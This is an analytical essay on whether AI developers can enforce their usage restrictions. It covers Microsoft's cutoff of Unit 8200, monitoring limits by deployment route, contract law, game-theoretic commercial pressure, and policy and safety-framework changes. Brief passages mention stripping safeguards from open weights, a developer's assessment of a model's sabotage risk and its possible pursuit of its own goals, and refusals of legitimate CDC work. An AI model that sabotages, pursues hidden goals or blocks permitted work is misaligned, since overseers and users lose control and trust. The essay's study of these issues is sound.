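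On 6 August 2025, the *Guardian*, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, published a much more specific allegation. It alleged that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls, according to CBS News' *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of some services after review over mass surveillance*. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. Nine days after the report, the company announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling.

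The reviewers used Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages, and did not listen to any calls. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September that the company does not open customers' content in this kind of investigation because it promises them privacy. The records showed the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, which supported parts of the *Guardian*'s account. Smith thanked the newspaper and said its sources outside Microsoft had information the company could not access.

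Microsoft then disabled certain subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. Unnamed sources in the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* said the company told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had violated Microsoft's terms. In his message, Smith said only that the evidence supported "elements" of the reporting.

Microsoft's final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, confirms that the company still supplies the ministry with software, professional services, Azure and AI services, including translation, and helps protect Israel's networks from attack. Covington finished its work after September without changing its factual findings. The disabled services stayed off after Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of them was within the terms.

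Unit 8200 had probably moved the recordings before Microsoft acted. Microsoft made its announcement 50 days after the *Guardian*'s article, but the unit appears to have moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the article. Intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, according to extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon commented. The unit probably kept the recordings, though it lost a supplier and had to move a very large archive.

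Microsoft cut off part of a powerful military customer's service and kept it off. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, took the episode as evidence that private companies, as well as governments, can operate "kill switches" against state surveillance. The episode supports that claim, but Microsoft could cut off the service only because the military unit was renting its computers, and it knew to act only because journalists had found people willing to talk.

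Some of Microsoft's later changes fit that experience. The company is tightening its reviews of national security work before it signs a contract, and it has added a channel for employees to report anonymously any concerns about how customers use its technology. Neither change requires Microsoft to read a customer's files. Employees who work on a project may notice and report a violation that billing records wouldn't show, if they know the rules and trust the channel.

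### What a developer can see on each route

Microsoft at least had billing records. A model developer may have less than that, depending on how the model reaches the customer.

| Route | What the developer can see | What the developer can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Its own service | Requests, answers and the account's history | A single answer or the whole account |
| Another company's cloud, such as Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Normally no content, except for models Anthropic has designated for review | The customer's access, if the developer hears of a violation |
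| A classified network, such as Claude Gov at the Pentagon | No prompts and no risk scores | Nothing in the model already delivered |
| Downloadable weights | Only what users choose to publish | Nothing, since it cannot recall copies |

Trained refusals are part of the model on all four routes, but anyone who has the weights, the files of numbers that make up a model, can retrain the model to remove the refusals.

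In its order of 27 August 2026 in Anthropic's lawsuit, the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the policy covering the Pentagon's use of Claude was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means on classified networks and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model there. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores each prompt for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Once a model is deployed, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. An updated version counts as a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving.

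These findings helped Anthropic win. The Pentagon had argued that the company might disable or sabotage Claude during an operation, and undisputed evidence showed that it had no means to do so. But this also meant that Anthropic couldn't stop an operation that crossed its red lines. Both red lines depended on the Pentagon keeping its word and on whatever Claude itself would refuse to do.

Anthropic could still ask questions, but the Pentagon held them against it. According to the Pentagon, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation in a conversation with a software supplier. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, cited such questioning in the memorandum that justified treating the company as a security risk. The court found no sign that the company had tried to stop the operation, and Anthropic's chief executive had told the Pentagon that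 it did not object. A developer that can't see how a customer uses its model has to ask someone, and a powerful customer can treat the question as hostile. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon keeps OpenAI's models in the cloud, where a developer has a better chance of running its own safeguards.

Developers who release downloadable weights often don't try to restrict their use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, as of January 2026. Only 106 (21.2%) came with a usage policy, and 61.4% had permissive licences, which let people use a model for almost anything.

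Some developers publish usage policies that users are unlikely to find. Alibaba has one for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but neither the models' licences nor their download descriptions refer to it. Most of the Qwen models use the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants rights so broad that Chae and colleagues see no room for limits on use. If Anthropic closed the investigation firm's account, the firm could download one of these models and use it to run the same agent on its own computers. The agent might be less capable, but nobody would be monitoring it.

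### Would a court enforce the terms?

Courts could in principle enforce some restrictions that developers can't enforce technically. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) studied 86 AI tools and found that all of them had terms and conditions, which US courts treat as contracts. They cite a 2006 article by the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley, who found that every court to consider the question had enforced terms that users accepted by clicking "I agree".

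Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that many of these restrictions may be unenforceable. A licence permits the use of something the licensor owns, and it usually relies on copyright. But a model's weights may be purely functional, which would put them outside copyright, and developers probably have no copyright in what a model writes. A developer could instead sue for breach of contract under state law, but federal copyright law overrides some such claims, and courts in some parts of the US will not enforce a contract that forbids copying what copyright leaves free. Federal laws against unauthorised computer access and breaking copy protection offer only limited help.

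The two positions are compatible, because a click can create a valid contract and a court can still refuse to enforce one restriction in it. The copyright argument is strongest against bans on using a model's answers to train a competitor, and Henderson and Lemley expect such terms to fare worse than rules on responsible use. A court is probably more likely to enforce Anthropic's ban on tracking people, at least against a customer who agreed to it, because that ban concerns how a customer uses a hosted service and has little to do with copying.

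It would not bind anyone who had not agreed to it, such as someone who bought the dossier from the investigation firm. Chae and colleagues see a similar difficulty in binding people who download models, because US courts are sceptical of terms that a website links to without making users notice them.

As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sought damages or a court order to enforce its terms, though some had suspended accounts. They think the likely reason is that the terms are legally weak, since these companies can afford lawyers. For hosted models, a simpler explanation is that closing an account takes minutes, and the developer would have little to claim in court because the harm falls on someone else, such as a person tracked by a customer. That doesn't explain the lack of lawsuits over downloadable models, where there is no account to close. Licences for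 open image generators such as Stable Diffusion prohibit harassment, but many people have used the models to make sexual images of real people without consent, and no developer was known to have sued them. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue the owners of websites that misused such models, but under public law rather than the licence.

Agents make the contracts harder to apply sensibly. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools. All the providers make users responsible for the tool's output, however much of the work an agent did unsupervised. Cursor and Replit require users to cover the company's losses from certain claims. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, customers use the product at their own risk, and the company caps its liability at the greater of $100 and the amount the customer paid. Treude concludes that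 this arrangement makes sense for a closely supervised assistant but is less clearly adequate for agents.

Such terms settle who pays after something goes wrong. They give the customer some reason to be careful, but even a careful recruiter might not foresee a health profile. They also give the developer less reason to look for violations, since the customer carries most of the risk. OpenAI has a better-designed term that protects business customers against some legal claims over what its models produce, unless they disabled or ignored relevant safety features. This gives customers a financial reason to leave the safeguards on, even where OpenAI can't watch them.

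Courts may also get few chances to settle what these terms mean. Newman and Sawicki found that 51% of the terms they studied include arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a judge. The overwhelming majority also let the provider change the terms at any time. They warn that the law on generative AI will develop more slowly as a result.

Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid than leave it to private contracts. California's AI Transparency Act combines the two approaches. It requires developers to put hidden markings in AI-generated content and to require licensees by contract to keep the system's ability to add them. A developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has removed this ability. Because the duty depends on that knowledge, a developer that never checks may never have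 to act.

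## Why does commercial pressure weaken restrictions?

A developer that could detect and stop a forbidden use may still prefer to allow it. The developer loses revenue by keeping a restriction, often within months. The harm from dropping it falls mostly on other people, such as the man the investigation firm tracks, and may never become public. This imbalance can affect a company's decisions even if nobody there is careless or dishonest.

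### Where the pressure comes from

The most direct pressure is a large customer's threat to leave. Suppose a customer worth $200 million a year wants one restriction removed. If the developer sees a 30% chance that the customer will leave, the expected cost of keeping the restriction is $60 million a year. If no rival offers a comparable model, the chance might be only 2% and the expected cost $4 million. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reminded Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, he was in effect telling the company that the chance of losing the Pentagon's business was high.

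Rivals add to the pressure just by being willing to take the work. Israel's Unit 8200, for example, reportedly planned to replace Microsoft's cloud with Amazon's. An employee at a developer can always argue that refusing a customer achieves nothing because another company will accept. That may be true of a particular customer, but employees at every developer can make the same argument, and if every developer is persuaded, none will refuse.

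Customer demand for fewer refusals and approval requests can weaken a restriction even if nobody asks to remove it. Developers hear from customers when a model blocks legitimate work, as Anthropic did when its model refused prompts from the CDC, but they seldom hear from people harmed when a model complies with a request it should have refused. Each change made in response to a complaint may be reasonable, but together these changes tend to loosen the safeguards. Customers also prefer agents that don't stop to ask for permission, so the human oversight that a policy depends on can shrink while its wording stays the same.

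Investors value a developer partly on revenue it has not yet earned. If they value a company at 20 times its annual revenue, a contract worth $200 million a year adds $4 billion to its value, and a restriction that rules out the contract costs it that $4 billion. A developer that has to raise money for computing power will find that hard to ignore. Outsiders can't easily judge how strong this pressure is, because managers can drop a restriction before any investor complains.

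### Substitution by open-weight models

Customers can also switch to a model with downloadable weights and run it where no developer can monitor them. On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies that use Chinese models of this kind. Over seven months, the committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They concluded that adoption was growing among businesses from startups to the Fortune 500.

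The committees attribute this growth to low cost, customization and performance close to that of the best American models. Airbnb's chief executive called Alibaba's Qwen "fast and cheap", according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on Kimi, from Beijing's Moonshot AI, and said it matched leading American systems at a lower cost. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the three companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

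American developers' usage policies allow all of that work, so the investigation is good evidence that customers can leave but weak evidence that restrictions drive them away. A developer would probably have to cut its prices to win Airbnb back, and permitting surveillance would not help.

A customer who objects to a restriction can more believably threaten to leave when another model can do the same work. The House Homeland Security Committee says that a few thousand dollars of computing is enough to strip the safeguards from the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer. An American developer found that this model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Withholding a capability from customers may therefore delay its spread by only months.

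American lawmakers see restrictions as a competitive handicap. When House committees extended their inquiry to DoorDash, they warned against forcing companies and cyber defenders to choose between "expensive or restricted U.S. models" and Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*.

However, replacing a model can take months, and Chinese developers are tightening their terms. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. A company that switches to a Chinese model to avoid an American developer's terms may therefore have to accept new terms when it wants the next version.

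### Why a sincere promise may not last

A developer can sincerely announce a restriction and still have good reason to drop it later. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, and Kydland and Prescott (1977) analysed it in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. The best plan to announce now may not be the best one to carry out later, even if the planner's goals stay the same.

In one of their examples, a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain. If people believed that it would never build dams and levees there, they would stay away. But they know that once the houses exist, the government's best choice will be to protect them, so they build there anyway and the government then builds the dams and levees.

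A customer can treat a usage restriction the same way. Suppose a developer announces that it will never let its agents analyse citizens' records in bulk. A government agency nevertheless spends two years building its systems around those agents, then asks for an exception. Refusing would cost the developer $50 million a year, and agreeing would cost perhaps $20 million in lost reputation, so it agrees. The agency had expected this. If it had believed the announcement, it would have designed its systems differently, and the developer might never have faced the choice.

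Kydland and Prescott show the problem in a model with two periods. A policymaker in the second period takes everyone's earlier decisions as given and picks the best policy. The best overall plan would also account for how expecting that policy affected those decisions. For a developer that has promised to keep a restriction, the earlier decisions include whether engineers took jobs there and whether legislators left an issue to the company. By the time a large customer asks for an exception, the engineers have joined and the legislators have turned to other issues, so the developer already has many of the benefits of its promise.

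They proposed binding policymakers to rules simple enough that any deviation is obvious, and making those rules slow to change except in emergencies. For example, they suggested a two-year delay before a new rule takes effect, compared with the 30 days in Anthropic's commercial terms.

### Tying one's hands and posting hostages

Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that negotiators can gain by giving up their freedom to concede. In his example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

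A developer could similarly promise that if it ever signs a contract that crosses a red line, it will give away more money than the contract is worth. More often it stakes its reputation, which is easier to do if it allows no exceptions. It can then tell each customer that granting them an exception would oblige it to grant the same one to everyone. Once it has granted exceptions, it can no longer make that argument, and the next customer will ask why they don't qualify.

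Schelling also described how such commitments fail. Reputation protects a promise only if outsiders can see both the promise and the result, so a secret contract removes that protection. Vague wording lets a negotiator concede while claiming to have kept the principle, and a shrewd opponent will suggest the reinterpretation. A developer under pressure might decide, for instance, that a hurried click counts as "human oversight". The third party can also release the promiser. In the house example, the seller could pay the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. Commitments that hold can also cause problems, because two parties who have both bound themselves may be unable to agree on anything.

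In *Credible Commitments*, Williamson (1983) studied promises backed by a "hostage", something a company loses if it breaks its promise. In the model in his *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), a supplier must invest in special equipment before it knows whether the buyer will take delivery. Suppose the equipment costs $10 per unit ordered, production costs another $20, and the product is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100 to the buyer. If the buyer can cancel for free, the supplier must charge about $35.50 to break even. If the buyer forfeits $10 for cancelling, the supplier can break even at $30. Agreeing to the penalty leaves the buyer about $1.20 better off on average.

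Engineers who turn down other jobs because of a developer's red lines are like a supplier who invests before knowing whether the buyer will keep its word. A developer could recruit them more easily if it put up a hostage, something it would forfeit by crossing those lines. But Williamson warned that whoever receives a forfeited hostage has a reason to contrive a breach. He imagined a king who loves two daughters equally and must send one as a hostage, and advised sending the ugly one because the recipient would be less tempted to keep her. Similarly, if a developer's penalty went to a rival, the rival would have a reason to accuse it of crossing its red lines. The money should go to someone else, and someone with no stake in the result should decide whether a breach occurred.

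### A game between two developers

Suppose two rival developers have the same restriction, and each decides every round whether to keep or drop it. The table shows their profits, with developer A's first.

| | B holds | B drops |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 10, 10 | 4, 15 |
| A drops | 15, 4 | 7, 7 |

If B holds, A earns 15 by dropping and 10 by holding. If B drops, A earns 7 by dropping and 4 by holding. A earns more by dropping in either case, and the same is true for B. In a single round, both therefore drop and earn 7, although each would have earned 10 if both had held. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same pattern in safety testing: once one company cuts back, the others feel pressure to match it, and all end up with less testing than they wanted and about the same relative positions.

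The developers can do better if they meet repeatedly. Suppose each holds until the other drops, then drops permanently in retaliation. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. It falls if a company is impatient, and also if it doubts that it will still be in business. Holding forever is worth 10/(1 − δ). Dropping now brings 15 once and 7 in every later round, which is worth 15 + 7δ/(1 − δ). Holding is at least as good if

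10 ≥ 15(1 − δ) + 7δ, which means δ ≥ 5/8 = 0.625.

Now suppose the rival needs two rounds to notice. The developer that dropped its restriction earns 15 twice before retaliation begins, and the condition becomes δ² ≥ 0.625, or δ of at least about 0.79. With a delay of *k* rounds, the condition is δᵏ ≥ 0.625, which means a unit of profit when retaliation starts must be worth at least 62.5% of a unit today. If the rival would never notice, no discount factor below 1 is high enough.

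Whether restrictions survive therefore depends heavily on whether competitors can see each other relax them. A rival can read a published policy the day it changes, but it may never see an exception in a confidential contract or a quietly relaxed safeguard. It would notice its own profit falling from 10 to 4, but lost business has many possible causes.

The threshold also depends on the profits. If one huge contract raises the reward for dropping from 15 to 30, δ must be at least 20/23 (about 0.87). If customers leave for open-weight models and the profit from holding together falls from 10 to 8, with the other profits unchanged, the threshold rises to 0.875. If that profit falls to 7, the developers earn no more by holding together than by both dropping.

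Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a related game. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between "Safe" development and "Unsafe" development, which was faster and paid more at once but increased the player's own risk of a setback. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. (For a patient player, that is like a discount factor of 0.8, which in the two-developer game would be just enough if breaches stayed hidden for two rounds but too low for three.)

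Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. The findings on opponents' choices and being behind come from exploratory analysis, after the researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed, and the 338 people analysed were not running companies. Still, these findings suggest that a developer losing ground to its rivals is most likely to drop a restriction.

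### Where the game misleads

Retaliation works better for ordinary restrictions than for red lines, because a developer can punish a rival only by dropping its own restriction. If a developer will never drop its red line, it earns 4 in every round while a rival that has dropped its own earns 15 without facing retaliation. The developer's commitment therefore gives competitors no reason to keep their red lines, so the penalty for dropping one has to come from somebody else, such as customers, employees or a court.

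The profits in the table also leave out any commercial benefit from restrictions. Some customers may prefer a developer that refuses certain work, and some engineers may refuse to join one that accepts it. Managers also have to consider the opinions of existing staff. Employees' concerns helped prompt Microsoft's first review of its work for Israel's Ministry of Defense. If a developer that kept its restrictions alone earned 8 instead of 4, it would do better to keep them even after its rival dropped its own. The market would then split between a strict developer and a permissive one. If a developer that dropped its restrictions alone also earned only 9 instead of 15, both would keep theirs without any threat of retaliation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise lists liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems among the factors that can keep competition from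 reducing safety.

Dropping a restriction may also be the right decision. The game counts only the developers' profits. A rule that stops a public health agency from doing its work may do more harm than good, and a rule against something that any customer can do with a free model may protect very few people. Cooperation between rivals is not always good for the public either. Economists use the same mathematics to explain how companies keep prices high without a written agreement, and developers that openly agreed to refuse a customer could face trouble under competition law.

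Finally, some buyers are also regulators. An ordinary customer can only take its money elsewhere, but a government can also threaten a developer's other business, for example by issuing a supply chain risk designation, which excludes a supplier from certain government purchases on security grounds. That could reduce the profit from keeping the restriction to well below 4. A legislature can also end the dilemma by imposing the restriction on both developers, so that neither can earn 15 by dropping it.

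### Five tests of a credible promise

A company's commitment is credible if outsiders can expect the company to keep it, either because they would detect a breach and the breach would harm the company, or because the company no longer controls the decision. The theory suggests five tests.

The promise should be specific, since vague terms make it easier to reach the convenient reinterpretations that Schelling described. It should be observable, because in the game nobody retaliates against a breach they don't notice. The developer should lose more by breaking it than it gains. It should be hard to amend, or the developer can avoid that loss by changing the promise first, which is the danger Kydland and Prescott wanted rules that are slow to change to prevent. A third party should judge whether the developer has kept it, because the developer will be tempted to excuse itself and whoever collects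 any penalty to find fault.

The table applies the tests to Anthropic's rule against tracking people and to an invented promise by a developer that wanted to be believed.

| Test | Anthropic's ban on tracking without consent | An invented stronger promise |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | Fairly, though "monitor" leaves room for argument | No contract will permit analysis of more than 1,000 people's location records without individual warrants |
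| Observable | Normally not, when customers use Amazon Bedrock | An outside auditor reads every government contract each quarter and publishes the result |
| Costly to break | Damage to reputation, if anyone finds out | The developer pays $500 million to a charity it doesn't control |
| Hard to amend | New commercial terms can apply after 30 days | Changes take effect after two years |
| Judged by someone else | Anthropic decides | An arbitrator whom neither the developer nor its customers can dismiss |

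A weakness on one test can undo strength on another, as when a large penalty fails to deter because breaches are unlikely to be found. If the auditor has a 50% chance of finding a breach, the $500 million penalty has an expected cost of $250 million, which is enough to deter a developer from breaking its commitment for a contract worth $200 million in profit. At a 10% chance, the expected cost is $50 million, and the developer gains by taking the contract.

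The hypothetical promise also covers only the contracts the developer signs. An auditor can read those contracts, but on a classified network neither the auditor nor the developer may be able to see how the customer uses the model. The limit of 1,000 people is arbitrary, and if it blocked a search for missing children, the developer would have to wait two years to change it.

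## How have developers changed their rules and granted exceptions?

A developer under pressure can change a rule for everyone or grant one customer an exception. Developers have done both repeatedly since 2024. Outsiders can check a rule change by comparing versions, but they may never hear of an exception. Some of the changes made rules stricter, and others loosened rules that had been blocking harmless work.

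### Changes to usage rules

The table lists the main changes at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the reasons that the companies themselves gave.

| In force | Developer | Old rule | New rule | Stated reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI | No "weapons development" or "military and warfare" | No use to "develop or use weapons" | Clarity | Looser |
| February 2025 | Google | No weapons, and no surveillance that violates international norms | Benefits must substantially outweigh risks | Global competition; democracies should lead | Looser |
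| September 2025 | Anthropic | No lobbying or campaign content | No deception, disruption or voter targeting | Old rule limited legitimate research and writing | Looser |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | No separate section on cyberattacks | A section on compromising computers and networks | Agents bring new risks | Tighter |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Extra safeguards for high-risk uses | The same, but only for consumer-facing output | Growth in business use | Looser |
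| November 2026 | OpenAI | Human review of "high-stakes decisions" | Human review of "high-stakes actions" | Clarity | Tighter |

OpenAI dropped the phrase "military and warfare" from its banned uses on 10 January 2024 while rewriting its whole policy page, as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported. In its changelog for the policy, OpenAI says that the update made the rules clearer and more specific to each service, but doesn't mention the military. A spokesperson first told The Intercept that the company wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply. In a later email, the spokesperson added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the new text made those discussions possible. The later explanation is more informative,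 because OpenAI could have made the policy clearer and still kept the ban.

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, objected that the new policy put flexibility and legal compliance ahead of safety, since much weapons and military work is lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, thought the narrower wording would let OpenAI support command-and-control systems while claiming to have nothing to do with weapons. OpenAI answered that the bans on weapons and on injuring people still applied to the military. It seems sensible that the new rule lets an army clerk use ChatGPT for purchase orders, which the old rule prohibited. It is much less clear whether the new wording allows an analyst to use it to sort intelligence for a targeting team.

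Google made a larger change on 4 February 2025. It had published a list of "AI applications we will not pursue" in 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The list included weapons, surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose went against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google promised not to design or deploy these applications itself, which didn't directly bind customers but limited what it could sell them.

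Google's *Responsible AI*, the post that announced the new principles, replaced the list with a promise to weigh benefits against risks and to stay consistent with international law and human rights. Google justified the change by saying that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing to lead in it, and that democracies should lead. The post does not mention weapons or say that the list is gone. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, called the change a broken promise. The digital rights group EFF listed four pledges that Google had removed, although the one on international law survives in a weaker form. Google (2026) says the revised principles still guide its work.

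By the spring of 2026, Google had agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", according to Fortune (2026). Google's ethics review still did not approve work on software for commanding drone swarms, The Next Web reports. Some limit on weapons work therefore remained after Google dropped its 2018 pledge, but outsiders can no longer predict it from the company's published principles.

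### Changes in both directions

Anthropic's August 2025 update made several kinds of changes. The company's 2024 policy, as it explained at the time, barred customers from using Claude to advocate for any candidate, party, issue or position. Read literally, that would stop a parents' group from drafting a letter to the council about a pedestrian crossing. Anthropic said that users had complained about how the rule affected policy research, civic education and political writing, so it kept the prohibitions on deception, disruption and voter targeting and dropped the rest.

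The same update tightened the rules on cyberattacks by adding a list of forbidden acts, though customers could still look for weaknesses in a system with the owner's consent. Anthropic had recently published its first report on malicious uses of Claude and was selling agents that could operate a computer. It also rewrote its rules on law enforcement in plainer language, which it said did not change what police could do.

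The third substantive change concerned high-risk uses such as legal, financial and employment advice, which require human oversight and disclosure that AI is involved. Anthropic said it was "clarifying" that these requirements applied only to consumer-facing output and not to dealings between businesses. If a lender has Claude score loan applications and shows the scores only to its own staff, the output isn't consumer-facing on a plain reading, even though a wrong score harms a consumer. Anthropic seems to have since closed at least part of this gap, because its current policy requires human review when an agent ranks job applicants, and normally only the employer sees that ranking.

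OpenAI's November 2026 update also made its rule on human review cover agents better. The 2025 version, preserved by ConductAtlas as OpenAI (2025), required human review before a customer automated "high-stakes decisions" in sensitive areas such as housing or credit. OpenAI now applies this requirement to "actions", which include transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect someone's rights or safety. The new wording covers an agent that files a tenant's eviction papers, while the old wording arguably did not, because the landlord had already made the decision to evict.

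OpenAI describes this as a clarification, and its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) uses the same word for the company's restrictions on training other models. Customers may not use OpenAI's models or their output to supply training data, feedback or scores for a substitute. OpenAI's stated reason is that such training can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards. The restriction also protects OpenAI from competitors, so a stricter policy does not necessarily hurt the developer's business.

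OpenAI has also partly restored vetting. In October 2022, it stopped requiring software companies to get approval before launching products built on its models. Two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register those products, and relied on monitoring instead. Its current policy requires prior approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses, and for services that resell direct access to the models.

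### How a red line changes by definition

When OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement earlier in 2026, it listed three restrictions: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), which OpenAI published on 8 July alongside new principles, says the restrictions are consistent with those principles.

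The principles are more detailed and in places more permissive. OpenAI will not support systems that select and attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization", but says that appropriate judgment doesn't require a human decision on every action. People must decide in advance what type of target the system may attack, for how long and over what area. A weapon that then chose its own targets within those limits could apparently be allowed, although most readers of "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" would have thought it was banned. OpenAI gives work on targeting extra scrutiny but does not rule it out.

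OpenAI similarly defines mass domestic surveillance partly as "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection, analysis or monitoring. That part of the definition might not cover a very large programme that a government had authorised with some constraints. Other parts would still apply, such as the ban on inferring people's sensitive traits and using those traits to disadvantage them.

OpenAI argues that elected institutions should decide how governments use AI, and says it supports legislation on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It also consulted employees and David Kris, a national security lawyer. The longer text gives outsiders more to check than a slogan does. For example, the principle on human judgment includes a warning that reviewers may defer to the system or lack time to assess its output. An operator with only a few seconds per target would fail in these ways.

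### Safety frameworks and competitor clauses

Developers have also changed their promises about their own conduct, and for these changes they have openly cited their rivals. Several frameworks contain a competitor clause, which makes the developer's safeguards depend on what other developers do. The argument for such a clause is that if only the careful developer pays for protections, it may fall behind while careless ones carry on, leaving the public no safer.

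| Framework | Condition | What the developer may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor close to causing catastrophe | May loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Another developer passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections | Might lower its own, while pressing the US government to act |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its requirements |
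| Anthropic, 2026 | Strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Must match or exceed their protections, delaying its own models if necessary |

OpenAI added its clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Before using it, the company must confirm that the risks have really changed, say publicly that it is making an adjustment, and judge that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the rival. The public statement is the most useful condition because it would let others notice the adjustment. But OpenAI decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and it has a commercial interest in finding that they aren't.

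One developer's use of these clauses can also trigger another's. If one developer ignores safety and a second lowers its protections in response, a third may count the second as a rival without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's promise to keep its protections above the rival's level slows this but doesn't stop it.

Anthropic's 2026 version works in the opposite direction. GovAI explains that under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong protections and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. It now starts from a lower level and will add more if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. The matching clause is hard to trigger because it requires all competitors to have strong measures. In an invented example with five competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of having strong measures, the chance that all five did would be only 33%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence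 about each competitor, and it acknowledges that it will often lack enough information. A weaker clause commits it to make "a significant effort" to match any single competitor's better protection if the cost is similar, but not necessarily to delay a model.

### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic wrote in its first framework that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities, as quoted by PC Gamer. In a later version, Anthropic described the framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped that language. Anthropic says it can still pause and would strongly consider doing so, but it has promised to delay only in certain cases that depend on its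 competitors.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so crossing one had not persuaded other companies or governments to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some protections needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that said the highest security standard for protecting model weights was "currently not possible". A statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, more bluntly mentioned "heightened competition".

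In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any developer's safety promises. GovAI's researchers are more sympathetic. They reacted badly at first, then concluded that openly dropping a promise was better than keeping one Anthropic wouldn't honour. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the clause about competitors had always allowed it not to. But they also say Anthropic failed to correct people who believed the commitment was binding, and they worry that other developers will treat the change as permission to weaken their own frameworks.

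The old policy may have given Anthropic a reason to avoid admitting danger, since declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive protections or a pause. Anthropic came close to this problem two weeks before it rewrote the policy. According to its policy log (Anthropic, 2026), the company determined on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. Version 3.0 of the policy then replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement.

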